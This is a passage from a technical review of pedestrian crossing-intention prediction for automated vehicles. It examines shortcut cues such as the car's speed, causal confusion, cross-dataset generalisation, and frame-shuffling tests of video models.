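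On professional basketball data, the past was still the largest contributor, but the other players and the ball now contributed too. Without them, the average error of Trajectron++ rose by 36%, from 4.86 to 6.62. In a version that Makansi and colleagues had modified to treat each neighbour separately, it rose by 57%. Real players also contributed more than random ones. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) reports a similar contrast for a later model, whose interaction features made an exceptionally large contribution on basketball data.

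The same design can thus ignore a type of information on one dataset and use it on another. This may also be true of crossing predictors and motion. If nearly everyone in the training data who is walking goes on to cross, learning how people slow down before stopping would do little to improve a network's predictions. A predictor's failure to use motion on PIE would therefore not show that its architecture can't use it. Makansi and colleagues similarly note that a Shapley value near zero doesn't prove that neighbours have no influence in the real world, because the model may have failed to learn that influence.

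What a Shapley value measures also depends on what replaces the original input. If a person's past trajectory is compared with that of someone standing still, the value includes the effect of movement. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), a virtual-reality study of people crossing near automated shuttles, instead compares its inputs with 100 random samples. For a crossing predictor, a motionless sequence at the pedestrian's last position would be a more informative replacement than another person's bounding boxes, because it removes the movement but keeps the position and size.

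*CausalAgents* (2022), a later study of vehicle trajectories, complicates the finding about neighbours. When it removed road users who had no bearing on the vehicle's path, the forecasting error usually changed by no more than 0.1 metres, but in some scenes by more than a metre and occasionally by as much as eight.

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, calculated a Shapley value for each neighbour in newer models. They found that neighbours do affect the forecasts, but that the helpful and harmful effects largely cancel out. QEANet, for instance, had an average error of 1.12 metres without neighbours, 1.05 with all of them, and 0.96 with only the helpful ones. The last figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because Jost and colleagues used the true outcome to decide which neighbours had helped, and even random effects would look useful after such a selection.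 Neighbours mattered more on a larger dataset from Waymo, where they reduced the error of a model called MTR from 0.89 to 0.70.

Jost and colleagues also trained QEANet five times from different random starting values. Each network was consistent about which neighbours improved its forecasts, but the five networks agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. A neighbour's importance therefore depended on the training run as well as the traffic.

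The scores for crossing predictors may be more stable, because a whole box sequence is a much coarser unit than an individual neighbour. Five different architectures all lost the most accuracy when their boxes were shuffled, which supports this. Smaller differences, such as the 0.4 points between speed and local context, are less certain. Researchers would need to train each crossing predictor several times and repeat the shuffling to find out whether speed and local context stay in the same order.

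## Testing where the usual correlations fail

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the data but doesn't reliably indicate what the pedestrian will do. A crossing predictor that relies on one will score well as long as the test pedestrians resemble those in the training data. Researchers can expose the shortcut by testing the model on cases where the cue doesn't match the outcome, such as someone crossing in front of a car that is speeding up.

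### Why a stopped car goes with a crossing

The obvious correlation to test in PIE is the one between crossing and the speed of the ego-vehicle. Rasouli and Kotseruba report that 63% of the crossing samples in the test set come from a stationary car and 85% from a car travelling at 10 km/h or less. A model that Azarmi and colleagues trained on speed alone reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74. PCPA's published F1 on PIE is 0.77 with all its inputs, though at a longer time to event.

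In *CAPformer*, Lorenzo, Parra Alonso and colleagues (2021) had already reported problems with speed as an input. Their transformer had an F1 of nearly 0.78 at its best and 0.75 with only bounding boxes and images. It therefore kept most of its score without the speed reading, but the boxes still show whether the car is moving.

A car's speed can be correlated with crossing for several reasons. The driver may slow down because someone looks about to cross, or the pedestrian may step out because the car is slowing down. A red light can also cause both, by stopping the car and giving the pedestrian a turn to cross. About two-thirds of the crossing samples in the PIE test set come from scenes in which the car faces a red light.

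In ordinary traffic these influences are hard to separate, because drivers and pedestrians react to each other. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, used data from a virtual-reality experiment in which the car did not react to the pedestrian. Twenty people stood at a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The approaching car either kept its speed or braked to a stop four or eight metres away. Wang and colleagues built a model of such pedestrians that reproduces two effects known from experiments. The speed of a yielding car and how far away it stops both influence when people start to cross. Earlier work that they summarise found that people cross more readily when the car stops farther from the crosswalk.

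*Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) adds evidence from simulated and real traffic. People seem to take an increase in the time the car would need to arrive as a sign that they can cross safely. But the real-world data contain nobody who decided against crossing, so they can't show how often people waited despite the same increase.

In PIE, crossings become rarer as the car's speed rises, but speed can have the opposite effect when the time to arrival is the same. Wang and colleagues' participants saw, for example, one car 32 metres away at 25 km/h and another 64 metres away at 50 km/h, both of which would arrive in 4.6 seconds. Several studies have found that people are more likely to cross in front of the faster car in such a pair, perhaps because a more distant car grows more slowly in their view. A model that learned to associate fast cars with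 waiting pedestrians would get the direction of the effect wrong in these cases.

### When the predictor controls the brakes

The source of the link matters. Suppose 100 people stand near the kerb of a road without traffic lights, and 30 of them will step out whatever the car does. Human drivers notice most of those 30 and slow down.

| | Person steps out | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | 27 | 7 |
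| Driver keeps the same speed | 3 | 63 |

In recordings of these encounters, 27 of the 34 people (79%) in front of a slowing car cross, compared with 3 of the 66 (5%) in front of one that keeps a steady speed. A predictor that learns only the rule that people cross when the car slows is correct for 90 of the 100 people.

Now the predictor replaces the driver, and the car brakes only if the predicted probability of crossing is above 50%. The car approaches at a steady speed, so the predictor gives everyone a 5% chance of crossing, and the car never brakes, even though all 30 people step out in front of it. The predictor identified 27 of the 30 crossings in the recordings and now identifies none, although the pedestrians behave as before.

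Bayes' rule shows which part of the calculation has changed:

P(crosses | car slows) = P(car slows | crosses) × P(crosses) / P(car slows) = 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.34 = 0.79

The 0.9 comes from human drivers, who looked at the pedestrian before braking. If the automated car slows for a speed bump, it slows equally often near people who will cross and people who will wait. The probability of crossing is then 30%, the same as for any other pedestrian, but the predictor still gives 79%. Machine-learning researchers call this mistake causal confusion. The model has learned to use the car's slowing, a consequence of the driver's judgement, in place of that judgement. An ordinary test set can't reveal the problem, because humans were driving in the test clips too.

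The result is different if people cross because the car slows. Suppose nobody steps out until the car gives way. The predictor gives a low probability, the car drives on, and everyone waits. The prediction is right every time, even though these people would have crossed if the car had braked. To choose whether to brake, a car's planning system would need the probability of crossing in each case, but a standard crossing predictor outputs only one probability.

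The link through red lights is less of a problem, because automated cars also stop at them and people will still cross in front. Real predictors also receive information about the pedestrian, so they would not fail as completely as the example predictor. When Azarmi and colleagues gave their models misleading speeds, AUC fell by 8 to 13 points, a substantial loss but far from a total one.

### Taking the speed away

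Azarmi and colleagues' alternative to speed is the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. They calculate it as

Δ = (δ₀ − δₙ) / dt

where δ₀ and δₙ are the distances at the two ends of an interval and dt is the length of the interval in frames. A program estimates the distances from the camera picture. All three models that they retrained with this input had higher accuracy and AUC with longer intervals. PCPA's AUC, for example, rose from 0.77 with 5 frames to 0.81 with 15. Errors in the distance estimates may explain this. A car at 36 km/h covers 1.7 metres in 5 frames and 5 metres in 15, so an error of one metre matters three times as much over the shorter interval.

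This rate still reflects how the driver brakes, so it doesn't solve the problem of control. A stricter approach is to train a network on the pedestrian's skeleton alone and remove whatever the skeleton reveals about the car. Leaving out the speed reading is not enough, because the joints drift and spread apart in the picture as the car approaches. Adversarial removal trains a second network to predict the car's speed from the first network's internal features, and trains the first to predict crossing while making the second one fail. Ideally, the remaining features describe posture and gait but contain no information about the car.

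Making a model's predictions completely independent of whether the car is moving would limit its accuracy, and we can calculate the limit from Rasouli and Kotseruba's counts. Crossings make up 79% of the samples from a stationary car and 13% of the rest, but such a model must predict crossings at the same rate in both groups. At best, it would predict a crossing for 13% of each group and be right every time. It would then miss about 658 of the 792 crossings in front of a stationary car, so its accuracy on PIE could not exceed 85%. The model might still be the better choice for a car that does its own braking, but it would rank below the current leaders on the usual test.

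Removing the car's speed also takes away a legitimate aid, because a model can't interpret a pedestrian's apparent movement without information about how the camera moves, as the example of the walker who drifts outwards in the picture showed. Engineers could keep only this legitimate use by calculating how fast the pedestrian moves over the ground and giving the network that figure instead of the car's speed. They would need accurate distances and the car's rate of turn. The driver would still influence the figure somewhat, since people adjust their walking to the cars around them, but a predictor is supposed to learn that adjustment.

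### Crossing in front of a moving car

A predictor that used only speed could not tell who will cross among people seen at the same speed. Rasouli and Kotseruba's breakdown by speed comes close to testing this for SFGRU and PedFormer. The table shows average precision on PIE. A random ranking would score about the share of samples that end in a crossing.

| Car's speed | Share crossing | SFGRU | PedFormer |
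|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Up to 5 km/h | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 10 km/h | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Above 30 km/h | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Both models beat a random ranking in every row, so they use more than the average speed. The gap between them is much larger in the middle rows than overall, where their AUCs are 0.87 and 0.94, so SFGRU's overall score probably depends more on the contrast between stopped and moving cars. But PedFormer's lead doesn't prove that it relies on the pedestrian, because speed still varies within each row. For example, a driver who brakes from 18 to 12 km/h during the observation window may be doing so because they expect the pedestrian to cross.

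Azarmi and colleagues looked at harder cases, in which people crossed even though the situation made crossing unlikely or dangerous. The figures below are the number of people whose crossing each model predicted half a second ahead. Some clips belong to more than one row.

| Situation | Clips | SingleRNN | SFGRU | PCPA | CAPformer | VMIGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car accelerating | 17 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
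| Car has a green light | 28 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Between intersections, no zebra crossing, car at constant speed | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Between intersections, person within 15 metres | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Everyone in these clips crossed, so accuracy equals recall and every error is a missed crossing. The models correctly predicted crossing for 12% to 41% of the people in front of an accelerating car and for 21% to 46% of those crossing while the car had a green light. PCPA's recall on PIE as a whole is 89% in the published results that Landry and Akhloufi collected, even though that test requires predicting further ahead.

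These samples are very small. PCPA's 7 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 65%, and SingleRNN's 2 out of 17 with about 3% to 35%. One pedestrian changes the result for the accelerating car by six percentage points, so the order of the models means little. All five models missed more than half of the crossings in both of the larger groups, which is more informative than their order. But they were tested on the same people, so a few unusually difficult clips would have lowered all five results.

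The missed crossings also don't prove that the models used a shortcut. Of the 216 people seen from an accelerating car, only 8% crossed, compared with 29% of the whole sample. Even a predictor that made perfect use of the evidence would start from a low probability in this situation, and it would often stay below 50% if the pedestrian's behaviour was ambiguous. Engineers could lower the 50% cut-off in this situation, because failing to brake for someone who steps out is far worse than braking unnecessarily.

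In all 28 green-light clips, the car was turning into the road that the pedestrian was crossing. A speed reading doesn't measure turning, so the models may have misinterpreted the pedestrian's movement. Azarmi and colleagues suggest adding the car's heading angle, which PIE records. For the clips with an accelerating car, researchers could replace only the speed reading with one from a braking car and count how many of the missed crossings the model then predicts. If it predicts most of them, speed is the likely cause of the misses.

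### From one dataset to another

Testing a trained model on footage from other streets checks many correlations at once. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained eleven models on PIE and tested them on JAAD, and vice versa. They left out the car's speed because JAAD has no measurements of it, so speed readings can't explain the results. All eleven models did worse on the other dataset, and some did worse than random guesses based on the share of crossings. Models trained on the full JAAD dataset did well on the part with behaviour labels, but that part consists of the same clips without the bystanders.

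The move also changed the models' usual ranking. General video networks such as I3D did about as well as networks designed for pedestrians, and no model was clearly the best.

Gesnouin and colleagues then averaged the predictions of three copies of each model, trained on PIE, on the full JAAD dataset and on its behaviour-labelled part. The averaged model based on the image network VGG16, which receives only the last frame, had the highest AUC on the full JAAD dataset, 0.76, compared with 0.64 for PCPA with sixteen frames. On PIE its AUC was 0.52, while PCPA had 0.69 and the recurrent SingleRNN 0.78. Most of JAAD's bystanders are far away, which a single frame can show, so a model may need less information about movement to do well there.

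The probabilities also became less reliable. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70 of every 100 predictions made with 70% confidence are right. Gesnouin and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidence using a separate set of examples. When they trained and tested I3D on the same dataset, temperature scaling gave the smallest average calibration error of the methods they compared, 0.042. With the averaged models, the error doubled to 0.085. A car that brakes above a fixed probability could therefore brake too often in one city and not often enough in another.

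These experiments don't identify which correlations failed. The two datasets differ in weather, how large pedestrians appear in the picture, and which people the annotators included. Any of these differences could make a model that relies on position less accurate. A model that relies on movement could also become less accurate if the car's usual speed differs between the datasets.

Landry and Akhloufi note that researchers still usually train and test on each dataset separately. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* does so to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. Landry and Akhloufi instead trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE and the full JAAD dataset together, without the car's speed as an input, and tested the same network on each dataset. Their ablation helps show how much of any drop in performance comes from removing the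 speed and how much comes from joint training.

| Training | PIE: accuracy | PIE: AUC | JAAD: accuracy | JAAD: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, with speed | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Separate, without speed | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Joint, without speed | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

On PIE, most of the drop comes from losing the speed. On JAAD, joint training lowers AUC by 0.08 and leaves accuracy about the same. Landry and Akhloufi interpret the lower scores as a sign that the separately trained models had overfitted to peculiarities of their own dataset. This fits the results, because an ideal learner would benefit from additional examples. But joint training is an easier test than Gesnouin and colleagues' exchange, because the network has trained on both datasets.

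*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from India with about 5,000 annotated pedestrians in dense traffic, by day and night and mostly away from signals and crosswalks. The recording car's speeds are spread evenly around a median of 30 km/h, whereas PIE contains many frames from a stationary car. Drivers seldom yield, and people hesitate, pause or change direction even after they have started to cross. In one pair of examples, the car in PIE gives way, so the pedestrian crosses, while the car in the Indian footage drives on, so the pedestrian does not cross.

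| AUC | JAAD | PIE | IDD-PeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame model | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| I3D | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| SFGRU | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| SingleRNN | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| MaskPCPA (PCPA with maps of the scene) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| PCPA | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Bokkasam and colleagues set aside 70% of the dataset for training, so the models had probably learned from Indian examples before the test. If so, the low scores suggest that the same models can learn less when a stopped car no longer separates crossers from the rest, rather than that they applied Toronto's correlations in the wrong place. Bokkasam and colleagues point out that a stationary camera makes pedestrians' movements easier to model, which would also have helped on PIE. Darkness accounts for part of the difficulty, since PCPA's AUC was 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night, but even the daytime figure is well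 below PCPA's score on PIE.

Scores drop in the Indian traffic, and so does the lead that some multi-frame models have over the single-frame model. SFGRU's lead falls from 0.19 on PIE to 0.03, and SingleRNN's falls from 0.17 to 0.05, but PCPA still leads by 0.15. These models also receive bounding boxes, pose and the car's speed, which the single-frame model lacks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of any lead comes from the additional frames.

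## Changing, removing and reordering the frames

A cleaner way to measure what extra frames contribute is to give the same type of network either one image or several. Qu, Zhou and colleagues made this comparison in *EfficientPIE* (2025) and concluded that one image is enough.

### One image or several

EfficientPIE is a convolutional network that receives a 300-by-300-pixel crop around the pedestrian, without pose data, speed data or earlier frames. Qu and colleagues justify this design with the following scores.

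| | PIE: accuracy | PIE: AUC | JAAD: accuracy | JAAD: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.844 | 0.818 |
| Several images | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.845 | 0.822 |

They also tried each of eight frames from the fifteen-frame observation window as the single image. On PIE, accuracy stayed between 0.868 and 0.873 whichever frame they used. On JAAD, it rose from 0.835 with the first frame to 0.844 with the last. Two training runs of Li, Zhong and Müller's model could differ by 0.014, so chance could explain all these differences.

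Qu and colleagues suggest that most pedestrians move so little and so smoothly in half a second that any frame gives nearly the same information. They add that a model can infer from the current frame what came before, as it can, for example, when someone is in mid-stride.

The short window limits what the result can show. The first and last of the fifteen frames are 0.47 seconds apart, in which a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 65 centimetres. In two seconds the same person would cover almost three metres, and could look both ways and slow down. One frame may be as useful as fifteen very similar ones, but a longer history could still improve predictions.

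The paper also doesn't explain how the second version combined its images. If that version averaged the results from separate images, it couldn't use motion, and the experiment only compared one static view with several.

The two versions could have made different errors despite their similar scores. Each was wrong about 13% of the PIE samples, so they could have disagreed on as many as 26%. For instance, the version with several images might have correctly predicted that some walkers would stop at the kerb, but made as many new errors about people standing still. To show that the extra images are redundant, Qu and colleagues would need to count the disagreements and separately score the predictions for people who stopped or started walking.

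The other fourteen frames did help during training. The final EfficientPIE still predicts from one image, but it trains on all fifteen frames, one time step after another. Its loss can also count errors on the previous step, to keep the network accurate on that step. This training method raised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.91 on PIE and from 0.84 to 0.88 on JAAD. Adding random noise to the network's outputs during training raised the scores to 0.92 and 0.89.

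So the extra frames added about four points when used as additional training pictures, although they had added nothing as additional input. In other comparisons, a multi-frame model may do better simply because it trains on many more pictures than a model that receives only the last frame.

### Intention scores in a table of crossing scores

For the final model, Qu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.92 on PIE, an F1 of 0.95 and a precision of 0.96. From these figures we can work out what share of the test samples had a positive label. The recall must be

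R = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = 0.95 × 0.96 / (1.92 − 0.95) = 0.94

If π is the share of positive samples, missed positives make up 0.060π of all samples and false alarms make up 0.039π. These add up to the error rate of 0.08, so π is about 81%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true share could be between about 69% and 95%.

That fits PIE's intention labels, which are positive for 77% of pedestrians, but not its crossing labels, which are positive for 28%. The calculation gives between 26% and 30% for PCPA, BiPed and a transformer called PIT, which are scored in the same table. The table therefore seems to compare EfficientPIE's predictions of crossing intention with other models' predictions of crossing action.

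The paper's text also supports this. It describes PIE as having intention labels and JAAD as using crossing action instead, and it reports only 995 crossing events among PIE's 3,980 training sequences. If 28% of the test samples were crossings, an F1 of 0.95 would require an accuracy of about 0.97.

The table is therefore poor evidence that EfficientPIE outperforms the earlier models on PIE. F1 is especially misleading here, because always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.90 if 81% of the samples were positive, but only 0.44 if 28% were. EfficientPIE did learn something useful, since its accuracy of 0.92 is well above the 0.81 it would get by always answering "yes".

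The labels also affect how we should interpret the comparison between one image and several. Each pedestrian in PIE has a single intention label, based on the judgement of viewers who saw mostly frozen frames, so one image may well be enough to reproduce that judgement. This would also explain why the choice of frame made so little difference on PIE, whereas models that predict crossing action usually improve as the crossing gets closer.

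JAAD's labels record crossing action, so its results are more relevant, but the accuracy figures are uninformative. EfficientPIE's final scores imply that about 15% of the JAAD samples are crossings. A model that always predicted "not crossing" would then be about 85% accurate, roughly the same as both versions in the comparison. The AUCs of 0.818 and 0.822 show that both versions ranked pedestrians well above chance and about equally well, but a single frame is enough to pick out JAAD's distant bystanders.

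Some of EfficientPIE's individual predictions also suggest that it relies on static cues. It tends to predict that people at a crosswalk will cross. In one scene it predicts that a blind man will cross, although Qu and colleagues say he plainly doesn't plan to. They attribute the error to the people near him, which they could test by removing those people from the picture.

### Longer windows and earlier predictions

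In 2022, Cadena and colleagues varied the number of frames given to Pedestrian Graph+, a network that receives the positions of the pedestrian's joints. According to Qu and colleagues, shortening the window did not significantly reduce accuracy on PIE or JAAD. Partly because of this finding, they used one image in their own work.

Xie and colleagues tested GTransPDM with observation windows of different lengths. On JAAD, accuracy kept rising as the window grew, while on PIE it rose and then fell. They suggest that the pedestrians in PIE, which was filmed in downtown Toronto, change their behaviour unpredictably before crossing, so older frames make the predictions less accurate, while behaviour in JAAD is simpler.

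But an ideal predictor could ignore the older frames, so the decline on PIE, like *MTF-Net*'s, probably reflects a weakness in the network or its training. The choice of test samples could also have caused the decline. A longer window requires a longer track, which excludes people who are visible only briefly, and Xie and colleagues don't report whether they tested every window length on the same pedestrians.

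The improvement on JAAD may not come from the pedestrians' movements either. Without measured speeds, the model may need a longer series of boxes to estimate how quickly the car is approaching.

*Spatiotemporal Relationship Reasoning for Pedestrian Intent Prediction* (Liu, Adeli and colleagues, 2020) tested much longer windows on STIP, a dataset of busy American streets filmed with three cameras. Its graph network links the pedestrian to nearby vehicles, crosswalks and traffic lights, and predicts whether the person will be crossing at each moment of the next one, two or three seconds. The table shows average accuracy.

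| Seconds predicted | Front camera, 2 s observed | Front camera, 4 s observed | Three cameras, 2 s observed | Three cameras, 4 s observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 79.6% |

With the front camera alone, doubling the window added about two points. With all three cameras, the gain was smaller for predictions one or two seconds ahead, and predictions three seconds ahead got worse. We wouldn't expect a wider view of the street to replace the longer history if that history had helped mainly by showing how the pedestrian moved. The earlier frames may instead have added static information about vehicles or crosswalks that had since left the front camera's view.

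The evidence for this is weak, because the test set has only 823 pedestrians and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The network also received two frames per second, roughly one per step, which is enough to track a person's changing position but not the swing of their legs.

In another experiment, on JAAD, Liu and colleagues removed all the network's connections between frames, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.0%. Removing only the recurrent unit that follows the pedestrian from frame to frame lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, since another unit still combined the frames. The larger drop shows that the network benefited from combining frames, but not whether it needed them in order. The task also included people who were already crossing, so several frames may simply have helped the network recognise what they were doing at the time.

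Two general video networks in the same study provide a rough test of whether frame order matters. TSN, which averages its results over frames, predicted what people would be doing one second later with 63.6% accuracy. TRN, which compares frames in sequence, reached 63.7%. Both did worse than assuming everyone would continue at the same velocity, which gave 68.3%, so perhaps neither network was good enough for order to make a difference.

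The value of earlier frames may also depend on how far ahead a model predicts. When Xie and colleagues shortened the time to event from two seconds to zero, scores on PIE rose quickly, but scores on JAAD improved only very close to the start of the crossing. They attribute this to the many distant bystanders in JAAD. Also on JAAD, the average accuracy of Liu and colleagues' network fell from 79.3% when predicting the next second to 71.7% when predicting the next three seconds.

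Neither study repeated these tests with a single frame. Researchers would need to vary the number of frames and the time to event together to find out when movement matters most. The time to event may matter because head turning predicted crossing earlier than walking speed did in the virtual-reality experiment.

### Inputs that contain only changes

GTransPDM provides more direct evidence that a crossing predictor can use changes between frames. The inputs to one branch of the network are how far the centre of the box has moved since the first frame and since the previous one, how this movement compares with a sloping reference line in the picture, and how much the area of the box has grown. This branch doesn't receive the box coordinates themselves, so if all the frames were identical, all its inputs would be zero.

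Xie and colleagues retrained the model with different combinations of its branches.

| Inputs | PIE: accuracy | PIE: AUC | JAAD: accuracy | JAAD: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the boxes | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Car's motion | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Pose | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Changes in the boxes and car's motion | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

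The version that receives only changes in the boxes needs more than one frame, and it ranks pedestrians on PIE better than the version that receives only the car's motion. The car-motion version's scores, 0.85 and 0.78, match those of the stationary-car rule, although the test samples are different.

The changes still combine the pedestrian's movement with the camera's, so this version may partly rely on whether the car has stopped. The changes can sometimes reveal the pedestrian's position as well. In the earlier example, where a person stood still while the car approached, the person's distance from the centre of the picture and the height of the box both grew by a third, so a drift of 67 pixels implies that the person started 200 pixels from the centre.

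Some or all of the advantage over the car's motion could therefore come from position. Xie and colleagues could check this by testing this version on people seen from a stationary car, because those people's boxes change only when the people move, apart from small annotation errors.

Conversely, a model can get information about movement without a sequence of frames. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* reports an F1 of 0.90 on the first version of PSI with a network that takes one set of features per pedestrian. Some of these features, such as whether the pedestrian hesitated, come from written descriptions by people who watched the video. Those people had seen the pedestrian move, so this result doesn't show that a single frame is enough to predict crossing intent.

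### Shuffled frames in general video models

Qu et al. and Xie et al. trained networks on different frames or different numbers of frames. Neither paper reports testing a trained network on shuffled, reversed or frozen frames, which would show more directly what the network uses. Researchers have run shuffling tests on models for other tasks.

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has the closest of these tasks, in which general models that handle text and video predict what a person is about to do. The videos come from cameras worn during everyday activities such as cooking, gardening and repairs. Each clip lasts at most ten seconds and stops just before the outcome of an action becomes visible. The model describes the person's immediate goal, how it serves the larger task, and what the person will do next. Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 100 by comparing them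 with human annotations.

Four models answered questions about 640 clips. The models received 16 frames in the correct order, the same frames shuffled, or only the last frame. The table shows the differences in score, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Correct order minus shuffled | Correct order minus last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.7) | −1.4 (−4.5 to 2.0) |
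| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.6 (−1.3 to 2.5) | −7.4 (−9.5 to −5.3) |
| Molmo2-8B | 2.4 (0.8 to 4.1) | −2.7 (−5.0 to −0.1) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.4 (−0.7 to 3.4) | −3.1 (−5.4 to −0.6) |

Only Molmo2-8B did significantly better with the frames in order, and three of the four models did significantly better with the last frame alone than with the whole clip. The models scored 34 to 41 points lower when they received only the name of the scene, so they weren't just guessing from the setting.

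Pan and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on the static situation near the end of the clip. The results support this, with some qualifications. The interval for Qwen3.5-Plus includes a benefit of more than three points from keeping the frames in order, so order may have helped even though the difference wasn't significant. The clips also stop immediately before the outcome, when the last frame is probably most informative. Crossing predictors usually get their last frame at least a second before the first step, so it may reveal less.

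Adding earlier footage didn't help these models either. When Pan and colleagues included the 15 seconds before each clip, all four scores fell, three of them significantly, by 3.6 to 6.4 points. But the models still received 16 frames in total, so fewer frames showed the action. Scores fell most on clips shorter than a second, by 10.5 points on average. A crossing predictor with a fixed number of frames would also have fewer for each second if engineers spread them over a longer period.

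The effect of shuffling depends heavily on the clips. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of short videos that show the same people, objects and background but differ in how events unfold. In one pair, a girl walking in a park gradually speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. Each pair has two questions, and each question has a different correct answer for each video. A model gets credit for a pair only if all four answers are right, which would happen 6% of the time by guessing.

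People got 98% of the pairs right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 48%. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. GPT-5 scored 46% with the frames in order, 4.5% with one randomly chosen frame and 3% with the frames shuffled, so it could use frame order when the answer depended on it. Shuffling may therefore have had little effect in *EgoIntent* partly because models did well with the last frame alone.

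Molmo2-8B, the only model with a significant benefit from frame order in *EgoIntent*, also had the highest *TimeBlind* score among models with downloadable weights, at 31%. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 26%.

Even the best models had trouble with the kind of motion cue that matters for crossing. On questions about how an event unfolds, such as its speed, direction or force, GPT-5 got 32% of the pairs right and Gemini 3 Pro got 37%. Part of the difficulty was that the models usually received one frame per second. With five frames per second, Gemini's overall score rose from 48% to 56%, but with ten it fell back to 50%. Longer windows likewise helped GTransPDM on PIE only up to a point.

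A model can also do well by assuming that events follow their usual course. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, found that video-language models kept most of their accuracy on existing tests when the frames were shuffled. They also asked three older models to put the events in instructional videos in order. On one dataset, the models gave the full order correctly for 33% to 41% of the original videos, but for 2% to 3% after the researchers rearranged the events. When a model got the original video right and the rearranged one wrong, it gave the same order for both in 80% to 93% of cases.

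A crossing predictor would make the equivalent mistake if it predicted that everyone walking towards the road will cross. Shuffling the frames would probably not reveal this, since most frames would still show someone walking.

### Shuffling with and without appearance

*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses video networks to identify 120 professional basketball players from clips of their free throws. The clips last 1.7 seconds on average, and the networks receive 16 frames from each. One version of the clips shows the player in full colour with the background removed, and another shows only the player's silhouette, which hides the face and jersey but preserves the body's outline and movements.

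The researchers trained and tested two of the networks with the frames in order and then again with the frames shuffled.

| Network | Input | Accuracy in order | Accuracy shuffled | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEV2 | Full colour | 98.0% | 96.9% | 1.1 |
| VideoMAEV2 | Silhouette | 95.5% | 43.8% | 51.7 |
| UniFormerV2 | Full colour | 97.5% | 93.9% | 3.6 |
| UniFormerV2 | Silhouette | 95.7% | 80.8% | 14.9 |

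Shuffling the frames reduced the networks' performance far more when they could not see faces and jerseys. The full-colour clips contain all the movement in the silhouettes, but the networks could recognise the players in them without using that movement.

In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues arranged the clips so that each player wore a different jersey in training and testing, which meant the jersey no longer helped to identify the player. VideoMAEV2 then identified the player correctly in 1% of the full-colour clips and 84% of the silhouette clips. For UniFormerV2, the figures were 23% and 89%. The networks trained on full-colour clips had learned to rely mostly on clothing, even though they received sixteen frames of a distinctive movement.

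The loss of 51.7 points overstates how much information the order contains. UniFormerV2 still identified 80.8% of the shuffled silhouettes, so that many must be identifiable without the order. VideoMAEV2 merges neighbouring frames in pairs at its first stage, which may make it particularly bad at handling frames that don't belong next to each other. Both networks had trained on shuffled clips, so unfamiliarity can't explain their losses.

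Another comparison better shows how much posture contributes. An image network identified 77% of the players from the silhouette in the first frame alone, and 90% when it received the frames as separate, unordered pictures. Three video networks that received the frames in order identified between 95% and 98%. A few postures therefore contained most of the information, and some of the remaining gap could come from differences between image and video networks.

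A crossing predictor can't use a jersey in this way, but it could use position in the picture or a stopped car similarly. To reproduce the experiment, researchers could train one crossing predictor on complete inputs and another on silhouettes scaled to a fixed height and centred in the frame, using only footage from stationary cars. If shuffling the frames worsened only the second model's predictions, the first would probably be relying on static cues even though useful movement was available. If shuffling worsened neither model's predictions, posture alone might be enough to predict crossing from silhouettes, or half a second might contain too little useful movement.

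### Clips that end in the same frame

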